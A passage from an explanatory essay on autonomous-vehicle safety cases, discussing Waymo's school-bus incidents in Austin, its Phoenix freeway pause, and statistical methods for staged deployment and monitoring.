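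Waymo later reported that its cars had 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin. That is compatible with the cars passing stopped buses there, because such a pass rarely leads to a crash. If one pass in 1,000 hit a child, for instance, 20 passes would cause an average of 0.02 crashes. Injury statistics would almost certainly not reveal the fault until it had occurred many more times.

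A safety case needs a separate claim about school buses, with its own evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails to stop for a school bus less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 300 encounters without a failure. The first incidents in Austin showed that the cars did not reliably stop, and those after the update cast doubt on the claim that Waymo could find and correct the cause. Koopman's objection holds in this case, although the incidents do not contradict Waymo's claim about injuries overall.

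In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. The Arizona Daily Star found that the federal reports listed no crashes connected with freeway construction in Phoenix. It also reports that through December 2025 Waymo had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, compared with 1.98 for human drivers. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

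The pause is evidence that Waymo was willing to reduce its operational design domain without waiting for a crash. But construction sites are a foreseeable part of freeway driving, and the EU regulation lists road works among the things an automated vehicle may have to detect and respond to. The pause therefore also raises the question of what evidence Waymo had about construction sites when it opened the service.

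### Staged deployment and monitoring

A company that cannot prove its claim before launch can limit how much harm it might do while it gathers evidence. It might start with a few cars on slow streets in good weather, then add cars, hours and roads as its driving record grows. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues for deciding how far the next stage may go, based on how likely the fleet is to operate without failure over a limited future period. The method calculates this probability using conservative Bayesian inference.

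The rule of three gives a simpler version. After 5 million miles without a serious crash, the 95% upper limit is 0.6 serious crashes per million miles. If the next stage adds 10% to the total distance, or 500,000 miles, the expected number of serious crashes in that stage is 0.3 at this limit. Each later stage can also add 10%, because the upper limit falls as the crash-free distance grows. The company from the example would need 19 such stages to reach 30 million miles. Doubling the distance each time would take only three stages, but the expected number of serious crashes in each could be as high as 3.

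This reasoning applies only while the new miles resemble the old ones. If the next stage adds rain or freeways, the earlier record provides little evidence about them, so the company should begin again with a short distance in the new conditions.

Monitoring has to detect more than crashes. The EU regulation requires the car to record events such as collisions, emergency manoeuvres and system failures. A car that does not recognise a stopped school bus may drive past it without any of these happening. In Austin, the reports came from the school district, whose buses carry cameras. A developer therefore needs a way to collect complaints and recordings from outsiders, and someone has to compare them with the claims in the safety case.

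Judging whether the car acted correctly can also be difficult. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a safety monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. To tell which, engineers have to reconstruct from the recordings what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on a model of how other people would have reacted.

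The company should also decide in advance which events will stop the expansion. In the worked example, it needed about 30 million miles without an unforeseen serious crash. One such crash would raise the distance to about 43 million miles. If engineers then changed the software to remove the cause, the company would have to show that the earlier miles still counted as evidence for the new version.
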